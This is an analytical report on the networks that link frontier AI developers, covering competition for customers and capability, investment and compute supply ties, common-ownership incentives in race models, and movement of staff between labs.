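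The clearest division among US developers is between business and consumer sales. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue is thought to come from business products, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, while *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini 2026) points to OpenAI's consumer business as an advantage. But the two companies still compete hard for business customers. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) attributes this partly to unpopular Claude models and an impressive one from OpenAI. This is one commentator's interpretation, but it assumes that the two companies compete for some of the same customers.

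The market has also become less concentrated. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. That is roughly the change from two equal firms to five. A typical customer therefore has more choice, though the index can't show which developers compete with each other.

### The United States and China

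Access restrictions keep most US developers from selling directly in China. OpenAI cut off software developers in mainland China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based, in September 2025. China also requires a security assessment before a company can offer generative AI to the public.

Chinese developers face fewer obstacles abroad, because anyone can download an open model. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open models had as little as 1.2 percent of OpenRouter's weekly traffic in late 2024 but nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, with an average of 13 percent over the year. Only about 5 percent of the platform's text was in simplified Chinese, so most of this use probably came from customers US developers could also serve.

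Competition between the two countries is therefore lopsided. Suppose a US developer sells only outside China, while a Chinese developer with the same products earns 90 percent of its revenue at home. If each country's market counts as a separate product, their closeness is 0.11. It would be 0.71 if the Chinese developer earned half its revenue abroad. The US developer has more at stake, because it competes with the Chinese developer everywhere it sells, while the Chinese developer earns only a tenth of its revenue where the two compete. A single closeness score doesn't show this difference, so a modeller could record two ties with different weights.

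Open models cause a further problem for the race model of Han and colleagues, in which two rivals split a fixed market income. If a customer leaves OpenAI for a downloaded DeepSeek model, OpenAI loses a sale, but DeepSeek may earn nothing because the customer can run the model on its own computers or pay another company to run it.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which slows Chinese developers down but doesn't stop them from competing. In a race model, the restrictions therefore affect a developer's speed rather than its ties. They would affect its ties only if it fell so far behind that it gave up, a "discouragement effect" that Bloom and colleagues mention from earlier models of patent races.

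How complete the customer network looks depends mostly on whether Chinese developers compete with those outside China. The working list has five Chinese developers and seven others, which makes 31 pairs within the two groups. If only those pairs competed, the network would have 47 percent of its possible ties. That is too low, since DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all rank among the ten developers whose open models were used most on OpenRouter. Adding ties between those four and the seven others brings the figure to 89 percent. The only ties still missing are those between ByteDance and the seven developers outside China, and even these may exist, because the ranking leaves out closed models.

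A complete network is therefore a fair first description of which developers compete for customers at all. But if the model gives Anthropic's ties to OpenAI and DeepSeek the same weight, it loses the most useful information in the data, which is how much each pair of developers competes.

### The contest for capability

Developers can also race to build a capability without sharing any customers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. DeepSeek could close the loop first without ever selling to an Anthropic customer. Specialisation and national markets hardly matter in such a race, and every developer with a realistic chance of winning competes with every other. The case for a complete network is much stronger here, though the network may have fewer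 than twelve members, since some developers on the list may be too far behind to affect what the leaders do.

Comparing the developers' best models on the same tests would measure this contest better than closeness in technology or patents, since it would show who is close enough to win. Bloom and colleagues use closeness in technology to estimate how much firms gain from each other's research, but it would be a poor measure here because two developers with very different methods could still be racing for the same result. Patents would also miss much of what AI developers know, because developers publish some of their methods and keep others secret.

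In the model of Han and colleagues, the contest for customers provides the market income and the contest for the capability provides the prize. The complete network is therefore the better choice for a short race, where the prize dominates, and it has no hubs to protect safe play. In a long race the market income dominates, so the uneven weights of the customer network matter more. A modeller who is unsure how long the race will last needs both, with the prize on the complete network and the market income on the customer network.

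## Who funds, owns and supplies whom?

Rival AI developers seldom own shares in each other. They are connected mainly through a few large companies that invest in several developers and sell them chips or computing time. Two of these companies, Google and Microsoft, are exceptions because they also train frontier models, so they own shares in their rivals. In late 2026, Anthropic's public offering made these ties much easier to see, because the company had to publish terms that OpenAI can still keep private.

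### Anthropic's investors and suppliers

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google owned 13.4 percent. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes these figures from the final prospectus. The two companies had paid about $51 billion for shares worth about $308 billion. Amazon also holds convertible notes that could raise its stake to 23.6 percent, though a cap currently limits how many it can convert.

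Neither company can vote its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to go public, reports that business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no votes. The seven co-founders control a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. But Class N shares generally become voting shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so someone who bought Amazon's shares could vote them.

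Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). All seven sell chips or computing. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of the shares, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). That leaves $6 billion for the other five, so the shares Microsoft bought in this sale can't be more than about 0.4 percent of Anthropic, which was valued at $1.5 trillion.

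Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers far more than they have invested in it. It must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. It has also committed $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and it pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic has also agreed to rent time on Colossus, xAI's supercomputer, for up to $45 billion, though either side can end that contract with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital.

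Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations total $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year from the end of September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). If Anthropic delayed a model by six months to test it, it would owe about $35 billion in the meantime, while its customers could leave whenever they liked. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes this mismatch. These payments are the same whether a developer works carefully or not, so they don't change which course earns more, but they do make the slower course more dangerous for a company that could run out of cash. The roughly $118 billion that Anthropic raised in November, before fees, would cover about 20 months of payments at the current rate.

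Some of the money comes with conditions that could affect the race more directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A developer that must meet a sales target to get its next payment has a reason to release products early.

### OpenAI and the others

Figures for OpenAI are less reliable. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) lists Microsoft's stake as 27 percent and that of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board, as 26 percent. These shares may be out of date, because OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). That round alone would have cut a 27 percent stake to about 23 percent. It would also have given Amazon, which invested $50 billion,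 about 6 percent, and Nvidia, which invested $30 billion, about 3.6 percent. The Japanese investor SoftBank has now invested $64.6 billion in total and owns about 13 percent, according to a Chinese news report on its accounts (每经网, *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%*, 2026).

The table also includes three entries from the dataset by Cen and colleagues: Nvidia's investment in xAI, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI and Google's contract with Meta. "Completed" means that the investor has paid, and "committed" means that the buyer has promised a firm amount. A "conditional" sum depends on a later event or choice. Amazon's and Nvidia's investments in OpenAI count only as "announced", because OpenAI's announcement doesn't show how much each has paid so far.

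| Investor or supplier | Developer | Stake or contract | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% of shares, no votes | Completed |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Notes that would raise this to 23.6% | Conditional |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% of shares, no votes | Completed |
| Google | Anthropic | $30 billion that Google can tie to revenue targets | Conditional |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | $10 billion of shares, no votes | Completed |
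| Microsoft | Anthropic | Less than $6 billion of shares, no votes | Completed |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 27% of shares, probably less now | Completed |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | About 13% of shares | Completed |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $50 billion of shares | Announced |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion of shares | Announced |
| Nvidia | xAI | Part of a $20 billion round in January 2026 | Completed |
| Google | Anthropic | Computing, at least $121.3 billion | Committed |
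| Amazon | Anthropic | Computing, at least $110 billion | Committed |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Computing, at least $44.9 billion | Committed |
| xAI | Anthropic | Computing, up to $45 billion | Conditional |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Computing, an additional $250 billion | Committed |
| Google | Meta | Computing, $10 billion | Committed |

The sums in the third column differ in status, so adding them up without accounting for that would be a mistake. In the dataset, 31 documents from February 2026 describe Nvidia's investment in OpenAI. One reported a letter of intent for up to $100 billion, another reported a deal of about $20 billion, and OpenAI announced $30 billion at the end of the month.

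Mistral's main investor in 2025 was ASML, which makes machines for chip factories and does not compete with Mistral. ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of the company and a seat on an advisory committee. The Chinese developers are much harder to place in this layer, partly because they publish less in English.

### What cloud companies get besides shares

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can order companies to hand over information, began studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. When it reported a year later, the investments came to more than $20 billion. The FTC noted in its summary that all three cloud companies were also building their own models.

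The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes rights that don't show up in a table of shareholdings. To varying degrees, the contracts gave the cloud companies some control over the developers, consultation rights and exclusivity. Staff were also concerned that the partnerships could affect access to computing and engineers, according to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025). The report doesn't assess whether anyone broke the law, and two commissioners agreed with only part of it (Ferguson, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

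Anthropic now describes similar problems from the developer's side. It warns investors in its prospectus that cloud companies may put their own computing needs first, or those of other developers they have invested in, and may learn things about Anthropic that help them compete with it. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11 percent in 2023, and those sales let the cloud companies see its prices.

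In a race model, these rights would affect how fast developers move and what they know about each other. Google could slow Anthropic down by giving it fewer chips, within the limits of their contract, and it probably knows more about Anthropic's growth than Anthropic knows about Google's. Armstrong and colleagues found that danger can rise when teams know how far along the others are, but they compared only cases in which every team has the same kind of information. Their model doesn't cover the unequal information that a shared supplier creates.

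### Money that comes back

Google invests in Anthropic and also sells it computing. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, identified 972 investment relationships among 1,246 AI firms between 2021 and 2025. It counts an investment as circular if either firm also bought from the other at any time in those five years. Circular deals were only 16.1 percent of the deals between AI firms, but they made up 46.4 percent of the money invested. In 64 percent of the circular deals, the investor sold to the firm it invested in, as Google does.

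The 46.4 percent is probably too high as a measure of circular money. If one investor in a funding round also supplies the developer, Frost and colleagues count the whole round, including what banks and pension funds put in. They also define circular deals more broadly than most news reports, which call a deal circular only if the investment and the purchase are parts of the same agreement.

A supplier can have ordinary reasons to invest in its customer. A company that rents out computing can see how fast a customer's use is growing, so it can judge the risk better than a bank can. Less innocently, the supplier may be funding purchases of its own products. The AI Now Institute's *Investigate Circular Spending Deals Across the AI Supply Chain* calls on federal authorities to establish when a sound investment becomes a sham trade that inflates a company's results.

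According to Anthropic's filing, Google and Amazon have invested much less in Anthropic than it has promised to pay them. Google's investment of about $33 billion would cover 27 percent of what Anthropic has promised it, and Amazon's $18 billion would cover 16 percent. Customers, lenders or other investors have to supply the rest. If they don't, Google and Amazon lose both on their shares in Anthropic and on their expected sales to it.

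Cen and colleagues document a longer loop that runs through Abu Dhabi. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the AI company G42 in April 2024. G42 was a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, which bought shares in OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion. OpenAI has promised to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, and it is building data centres with G42 in the United Arab Emirates. These companies have an interest in each other's success, but no entry shows Microsoft's $1.5 billion passing through MGX to OpenAI, and OpenAI's promise to Microsoft is more than 160 times as large. A search for loops that ignores amounts would find this one however small Microsoft's investment was.

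### The broadest public dataset

Data on the whole industry can show how far these patterns extend beyond a few famous deals. Cen and colleagues built the broadest public dataset automatically. For each of 36 model developers, a program searches Google month by month from November 2022, once with words such as "partnership" and "alliance" and once with words such as "investment" and "licensing". It collects up to 15 results from each general search and up to five from each of three news sites. A language model reads every page twice and lists the pairs of organisations that the text connects. Further steps label the type, direction and status of each relation.

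By the end of October 2026 the program had extracted 100,079 relations from over 13,000 documents. Cen and colleagues then merged different names for the same organisation and removed individuals, ties that had ended, and organisations with fewer than three entries. This left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 edges. An edge is one kind of relation between one pair in one month, so a long relationship that journalists often mention produces many edges. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, for example, appears in all 48 months.

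Google has the most ties (1,345), followed by Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). Amazon (522) and Meta (488) are well behind. Mistral has 351, Alibaba 221 and xAI 206. The top fifteen organisations are all among the 36 from which the search started, which inflates their numbers. The order also depends on the measure. OpenAI comes first on PageRank, which gives more weight to ties to other well-connected organisations, and Nvidia comes first by the number of organisations it reaches within two steps down the supply chain.

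None of these measures shows who depends on whom. Cen and colleagues also use SpringRank, a score that places suppliers above the organisations they supply and works even when supply ties form loops. TSMC ranks highest, followed by chip and data-centre companies such as Groq, Crusoe and Broadcom. Government bodies and business customers such as Uber are at the bottom. This ranking is more useful for a race model because a company near the top can change how fast several developers work.

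Concentration is high, with the top 10 percent of companies having 80 percent of the ties. The network has 3,677 companies, but its Herfindahl–Hirschman index is 0.020 on a scale from zero to one, the same as if it had 51 equally connected companies. Chips and computing are the most concentrated part, equivalent to 18 equally connected companies, and investment is the least, equivalent to 83. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures conflict. The share of the top 10 percent has risen since 2023, but so has the equivalent number of equally connected companies, which points towards less concentration.

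The network also divides into groups whose members have unusually many ties to each other. OpenAI and Microsoft are in one group, with AMD, Oracle and SoftBank. Anthropic and Amazon are in another, and Google, Meta and Mistral are each in a different one. DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance are in a group with Huawei. The groups overlap a good deal, since 55.4 percent of all edges cross from one group to another, but they are more distinct when only investments count. This is consistent with each leading developer having its own circle of backers and a few large companies belonging to several circles.

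Cen and colleagues look for chokepoints by counting an organisation's neighbours outside its own group. In chips and computing, Nvidia has the most with 165, and AMD is second with 48. The method is worse at finding suppliers with few but vital customers. TSMC has only 27 such neighbours, yet it manufactures chips for both Nvidia and AMD, and losing it would hurt most of the network.

Cen and colleagues checked 50 random entries against the original pages. They confirmed 45, found one with the wrong status, and couldn't check the other four, mostly because the pages had disappeared. This is a good result for a small sample, but the check covered only names, types and status. It left out the direction of ties, which matters a great deal when they record who supplies or owns whom. The check also can't show how many real ties are missing. The search was in English, ran from San Francisco, and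 had no access to paywalled pages or commercial databases of private deals. Four fifths of the monthly ties each rest on a single document.

### Direct ties and shared ones

Direct shareholdings connect only about seven of the 66 pairs of frontier developers. Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns shares in Anthropic. The other four pairs count only if the investors have kept shares from older investments: Google bought into SpaceX in 2015, and SpaceX later took over xAI; Microsoft put a small sum into Mistral in 2024; and Alibaba backed both Moonshot and Zhipu. The owner in every pair is Google, Microsoft or Alibaba, which all run large cloud businesses. The rivals OpenAI and Anthropic have no known stake in each other.

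Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia has also invested in xAI. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, sees such stakes as hedges in case a large company's own AI work falls behind. That would explain why Microsoft, which owns a quarter of OpenAI, also wanted a small stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor.

Rivals supply each other directly more often than one would expect from the shareholdings. Google sells computing to Anthropic and Meta, and Microsoft sells it to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to one entry in the dataset, ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The supplier in most of these ties is again a cloud company, but the Colossus contract is an exception. xAI built Colossus to train its own models and now rents part of it to Anthropic, which is therefore paying a rival for computing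 that speeds up its own development. The 90-day exit clause means that xAI could also withdraw that computing at short notice.

A shared supplier can also stop being neutral when one of its customers buys a large stake in it. Scale AI had prepared training data for Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta before Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the company in June 2025, partly to hire its chief executive.

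Nvidia, Amazon and TSMC are best kept as separate nodes. Replacing them with ties between developers that share a supplier would simplify the network but lose most of the information, because Nvidia alone would connect almost every developer to almost every other, whatever the other contracts looked like. Keeping the suppliers as nodes also lets a modeller examine what happens if one of them cuts its deliveries.

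### How a shared investor could change a race

An investor with shares in two rivals gains little if one of them succeeds only at the other's expense. If the investor has influence over them, it may want them to compete less fiercely. Economists measure this with a weight:

λij = Σk γik βjk / Σk γik βik

The letters i and j are two firms, and k stands for each owner in turn. βjk is owner k's financial stake in firm j, and γik is its share of control over firm i. The formula assumes that a firm's managers serve its owners in proportion to their control, and that each owner cares about the total value of its shares. The top of the fraction is what firm i's controlling owners gain from firm j's profit, and the bottom is what they gain from firm i's own. If λij is zero, firm i ignores its rival's profit, and if it is 0.5, firm i treats a dollar of that profit as worth 50 cents of its own.

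Suppose that an investor owns 20 percent of each of two labs, and a founder owns the other 80 percent of the first. If votes are proportional to shares, the first lab's weight on the second is

(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.04 / 0.68 ≈ 0.06.

If the investor's shares have no votes, its control is zero, the top of the fraction is zero, and so is the weight.

The second lab may put a very different weight on the first. If thousands of small shareholders own its other 80 percent, the denominator is barely more than 0.04 and the weight is close to 1. Taken literally, this means the second lab would value its rival's profit almost as much as its own, because one shareholder with a fifth of the votes would get its way completely. That is hard to believe, and it shows how much the weight depends on the assumption about control.

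If a small shared investor led each company to put a weight of 0.06 on its rival's points, the two-company race game that Pham and colleagues describe would hardly change. At a maximum risk of 30 percent, a company with a safe rival gains 26.1 points by playing unsafe, and the rival loses 53.6. Playing safe becomes the better choice only if the company's weight on the rival's points is above 0.49, and even then it would play unsafe against an unsafe rival. With no weight on each other's points, two safe companies would both stay safe only if the maximum risk were at least 51.5 percent. A weight of 0.06 lowers that threshold to 48.9 percent, so it matters only when the decision was already close.

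Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia hold Anthropic shares without votes, so their holdings add no weight on OpenAI's profit when the formula is applied to Anthropic. The formula also works poorly for Anthropic's trust, which has control but no financial stake and so adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator. If the trust had all the control, the formula would be zero divided by zero. The theory assumes that whoever controls a company wants profit, and Anthropic designed the trust so that this would not be true.

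A direct stake, by contrast, changes the owner's incentives even if it carries no votes. If Google takes a customer from Anthropic and Anthropic loses $100 of profit, Google loses $13.40 through its shares. Google's weight on Anthropic's profit is therefore about 0.13, while Anthropic's weight on Google's is zero. Microsoft's weight on OpenAI's profit would be between 0.23 and 0.27. Neither is near the 0.49 that the game requires, though real payoffs could be quite different.

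The formula counts only an investor's profit from shares, so it leaves out income from supplying the developers. Nvidia owns parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but it also sells more chips when they all try to outgrow each other. An investor in that position may prefer a fast race to a calm one.

### Does common ownership soften competition?

Economists disagree about whether shared investors have the predicted effect in practice. The dispute started with US airlines, where the same large investment funds often hold shares in several competitors. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that ticket prices on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been with separate owners. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) re-examined the evidence and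 traced the result to the airlines' market shares, which are part of the measure used in the 2018 paper, rather than to who owned the airlines.

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) tested the theory on breakfast cereal and found that prices were more consistent with each company maximising its own profit. In support of the theory, Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2023) found in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* that executives' pay depends less on their own company's performance when its owners also hold shares in competitors. Shared ownership could therefore weaken competition without anyone telling managers to compete less aggressively.

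None of this research transfers easily to frontier AI. It is mostly about funds that hold small voting stakes in hundreds of companies and sell them nothing. Amazon and Nvidia have far more at stake in each developer and fewer votes, but their contracts also give them influence. The research also measures prices, and nobody knows whether an owner that wanted higher prices would also want slower or more careful development. Until there is better evidence, a modeller could start with a weight of zero for shared investors without votes, and a weight equal to the size of the stake for a developer that owns part of a rival.

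## Who hires from whom?

Staff have moved between most pairs of developers outside China, while direct shareholdings connect only about seven of the 66 pairs on the working list. Because staff moves are so widespread, their number and direction are more informative than whether any occurred. In 2025 and 2026, Google was a major source of staff for its rivals, and Anthropic gained more people for each one it lost than OpenAI or Meta did. It is much less clear whether these moves change how carefully a developer works, which is the most important question for a race model.

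### How career records become a network

Most hiring data come from online profiles in which people list their employers and dates. If someone worked at Google until May 2025 and at OpenAI from June 2025, that counts as one move from Google to OpenAI. All the moves from Google to OpenAI in a year form one tie, with a direction, a date and a weight equal to the number of people who moved. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) dates each move by the year the new job began. It treats subsidiaries as part of their parent company, so a transfer from DeepMind to another part of Google doesn't count.

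A firm's inflow is the number of people it hires from other firms in the network, and its outflow is the number it loses to them. PageRank also takes account of where the hires come from:

PRᵢ = (1 − α)/n + α Σⱼ PRⱼ × wⱼᵢ/sⱼ

Here n is the number of firms, wⱼᵢ is the number of people who moved from firm j to firm i, sⱼ is firm j's total outflow, and α is 0.85. A firm's PageRank is the long-run share of time that a hypothetical worker who changes jobs forever would spend there. At each change, the worker has an 85 percent chance of following a randomly chosen leaver from the current firm and a 15 percent chance of picking any firm at random.

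The measure can behave oddly when there are few firms. Suppose that three labs exchange staff in one year:

| Lab | Lost to A | Lost to B | Lost to C | Hired in total | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 30 | 10 | 4 | 0.42 |
| B | 4 | – | 0 | 35 | 0.44 |
| C | 0 | 5 | – | 10 | 0.14 |

Lab A hired four people and lost 40, yet it scores almost as high as B, which hired 35, because everyone who left B went to A and so A receives most of B's score. A few such moves matter less in a network of thousands of firms, but they could determine the ranking among a dozen developers. Plain counts of arrivals and departures are safer for a group that small.

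### A large network without the leading labs

The broadest study of AI hiring covers many firms outside the frontier but leaves out most frontier firms. Li and colleagues built annual networks for 2010 to 2022 from a database of about 535 million employment records in 58 countries. They label a job as AI work if its title or description contains any of 213 terms, which include "reinforcement learning" but also "logistic regression" and "semiconductor". The data therefore cover many analysts and chip engineers who have never trained a large model. The study classifies a move by the job the person leaves, so it counts a machine-learning engineer who becomes a shop manager at Walmart but not a physicist who leaves a non-AI job to train models at Google.

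AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. Among firms that hired any AI staff from other firms, the top tenth made 55.8 percent of these hires in 2010 and 73.0 percent in 2022. For all other labour, the top tenth's share stayed at about 83 percent. AI hiring was therefore approaching the concentration that is normal in the labour market, but was still below it in 2022.

The firms at the centre also changed more often in AI hiring than in other hiring. Li and colleagues define the core as the top tenth of firms by PageRank. From one year to the next, the US core kept an average of 72.6 percent of its members in AI hiring and 90.5 percent in other hiring. The gap was similar in Europe (66.9 against 91.0 percent) and larger in Southeast Asia (32.0 against 79.8 percent). Li and colleagues conclude that firms outside the core still have a good chance of joining it.

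That reading may be too generous for the very top of the industry. The US network had 2,255 firms in 2022, so its core had more than 200 members, and much of the turnover could have been among firms close to the cut-off. The top five firms in 2022 were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, none of them a newcomer. Some of the turnover is probably noise, because a few hires can lift a firm into the core when the network is small. In 2010, only eight Southeast Asian firms hired any AI staff from other firms in the network, and each hired the same number.

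A more basic limit is that the study leaves out most frontier developers. It covers only publicly traded companies with headquarters in the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia, and it stops in 2022 because records of job moves get worse after that. Of the twelve developers on the working list, only Google, Meta and Microsoft could appear. OpenAI, Anthropic and all the Chinese developers are absent. An updated version could add Anthropic, which is now publicly traded, but not OpenAI.

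### Moves between frontier developers

Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki used public information from August 2026 to follow 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. The other 40 percent went elsewhere, some to start companies.

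A hiring map from 2023 would be a poor guide to 2026. DeepMind still hires more of these people than it loses, but its ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to just over 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. DeepMind's share of the hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Mistral and Anthropic gained most from that decline.

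Other sources report a few more ties, but they measure them differently. Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline* summarises an analysis which found that about a quarter of OpenAI's hires came from Google, and that nearly half of its hires over three years came from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft. Wayt's *Elon Musk's xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent* reports that xAI had hired at least 40 former Google employees by 2025 and had also recruited from Meta, Amazon and ByteDance.

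| From | To | What the source measured | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Anthropic | 25% of technical leavers | Year to August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Meta | 21% of technical leavers | Year to August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | OpenAI | 14% of technical leavers | Year to August 2026 |
| Google | OpenAI | About a quarter of OpenAI's hires | About three years |
| Google | xAI | At least 40 people | 2023 to 2025 |
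| OpenAI | Anthropic | 8 moves for every one back | Published in May 2025 |
| ByteDance | xAI | Some hires, number unknown | By 2025 |

These numbers can't serve as weights in one network, because they are shares of different totals. The tie from Google to OpenAI is probably the largest in the table. OpenAI grew from around 1,000 employees to more than 4,000 over the period, so a quarter of its hires would be at least 750 people. The 14 percent of people leaving DeepMind who went to OpenAI in one year must be a much smaller group, but Zeki's published figures don't show how small.

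If a single move counts as a tie, the network outside China is nearly complete. Reports of individual and group moves cover at least 15 of the 21 pairs among the seven developers there. Of the six pairs with no reported move, four involve Mistral, which is small. The other two are Microsoft with Meta and Microsoft with xAI, though someone has almost certainly moved between Microsoft and Meta.

Zeki's count leaves out managers and executives, who may have more influence on safety policy than most engineers. In 2026 Anthropic hired co-founders of OpenAI and xAI and Microsoft's president of AI platform (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*). It also recruited Google's head of data-centre design, according to *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* (Udinmwen, 2026). Someone who knows how to build data centres quickly could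 speed up a developer without working on its models.

There is much less data on Chinese developers. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, remark that DeepSeek and Moonshot don't compete for the same talent pool as the leading Western labs, but give no figures. Zeki finds that ByteDance's share of hiring in the Asia-Pacific region is growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the United States is attracting new AI talent at its lowest rate in over a decade. That would fit a hiring network split between the United States and China, but it doesn't show who works for whom. Nobody seems to have published counts of moves among the five Chinese developers on the working list, so a modeller should mark those ties as unknown rather than zero.

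### Why raw ratios mislead

The best-known figures on hiring between labs are now out of date. In its May 2025 report on tech talent, SignalFire (2025) found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the same ratio for DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and promotes its own data platform. It used LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves. The June 2026 report, SignalFire (2026), covers the mix of jobs inside six AI labs but gives no new figures for moves between them.

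A lopsided ratio can reflect the labs' sizes rather than a preference among staff for one of them. Suppose that one lab has 4,000 people, another has 500, and each loses 1 percent of its staff to the other in a year. Forty people leave the larger lab for the smaller one and five go the other way, a ratio of 8 to 1, even though staff at both labs are equally likely to switch. SignalFire partly attributes the 11 to 1 ratio to DeepMind's larger team.

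The simplest correction is to divide by headcount. In the example, this turns 8 to 1 into 1 to 1. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic when SignalFire collected its data, the corrected ratio would be about 2.7 to 1, still a clear lead for Anthropic but a much smaller one. An accurate correction requires the number of engineers at each lab in the same year, and published headcounts are seldom that precise. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI*, puts the company at roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, but that figure is more than a year too late and includes all staff, not just engineers.

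Headcount alone ignores how much each lab is hiring. A better expectation is

expected moves from i to j = Lᵢ × hⱼ,

where Lᵢ is the number of people who leave lab i, and hⱼ is lab j's share of all the hires that employers other than i make. Suppose that a tenth of the staff leave each lab in the example, so the large one loses 400 people and the small one loses 50. If each lab makes 10 percent of the hires open to the other's leavers, the formula predicts 40 moves to the small lab and five back, exactly as observed. Now suppose that the small lab is growing fast and makes 20 percent of the hires. The formula predicts 80 moves to it, so the 40 that took place are only half as many as expected. The small lab would have an 8 to 1 advantage in the raw figures while being unusually bad at attracting this rival's staff.

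Li and colleagues make a similar comparison between sectors, using the moves of non-AI staff to predict where AI staff will go. Zeki's finding about frontier developers, that 25 percent of people leaving DeepMind joined Anthropic, needs the same kind of comparison. If Anthropic made a quarter of all hires for the jobs open to those leavers, it did not hire from DeepMind at an unusually high rate.

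Small counts also make the ratio unreliable. Five moves in one year could easily have been three or eight by chance, which would have made the ratio in the example 13 to 1 or 5 to 1.

Growth also inflates the ratio of arrivals to departures. If a lab loses a share d of its staff in a year and still grows by a share g, the ratio is 1 + g/d. Two labs that each lose 10 percent of their staff keep people equally well, but if one doubles in size and the other grows by 10 percent, their ratios are 11 to 1 and 2 to 1.

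According to Zeki, research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152 percent a year at Anthropic and 97 percent at OpenAI. Together with the companies' 2025 ratios of hires to departures, these growth rates imply that Anthropic lost about 7 percent of these staff in a year and OpenAI about 21 percent. If OpenAI had lost staff at Anthropic's rate, its ratio would have been about 14 to 1 instead of 5.7 to 1. So Anthropic's faster growth explains some of the gap between the two ratios, and its better retention explains the rest. This calculation is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years.

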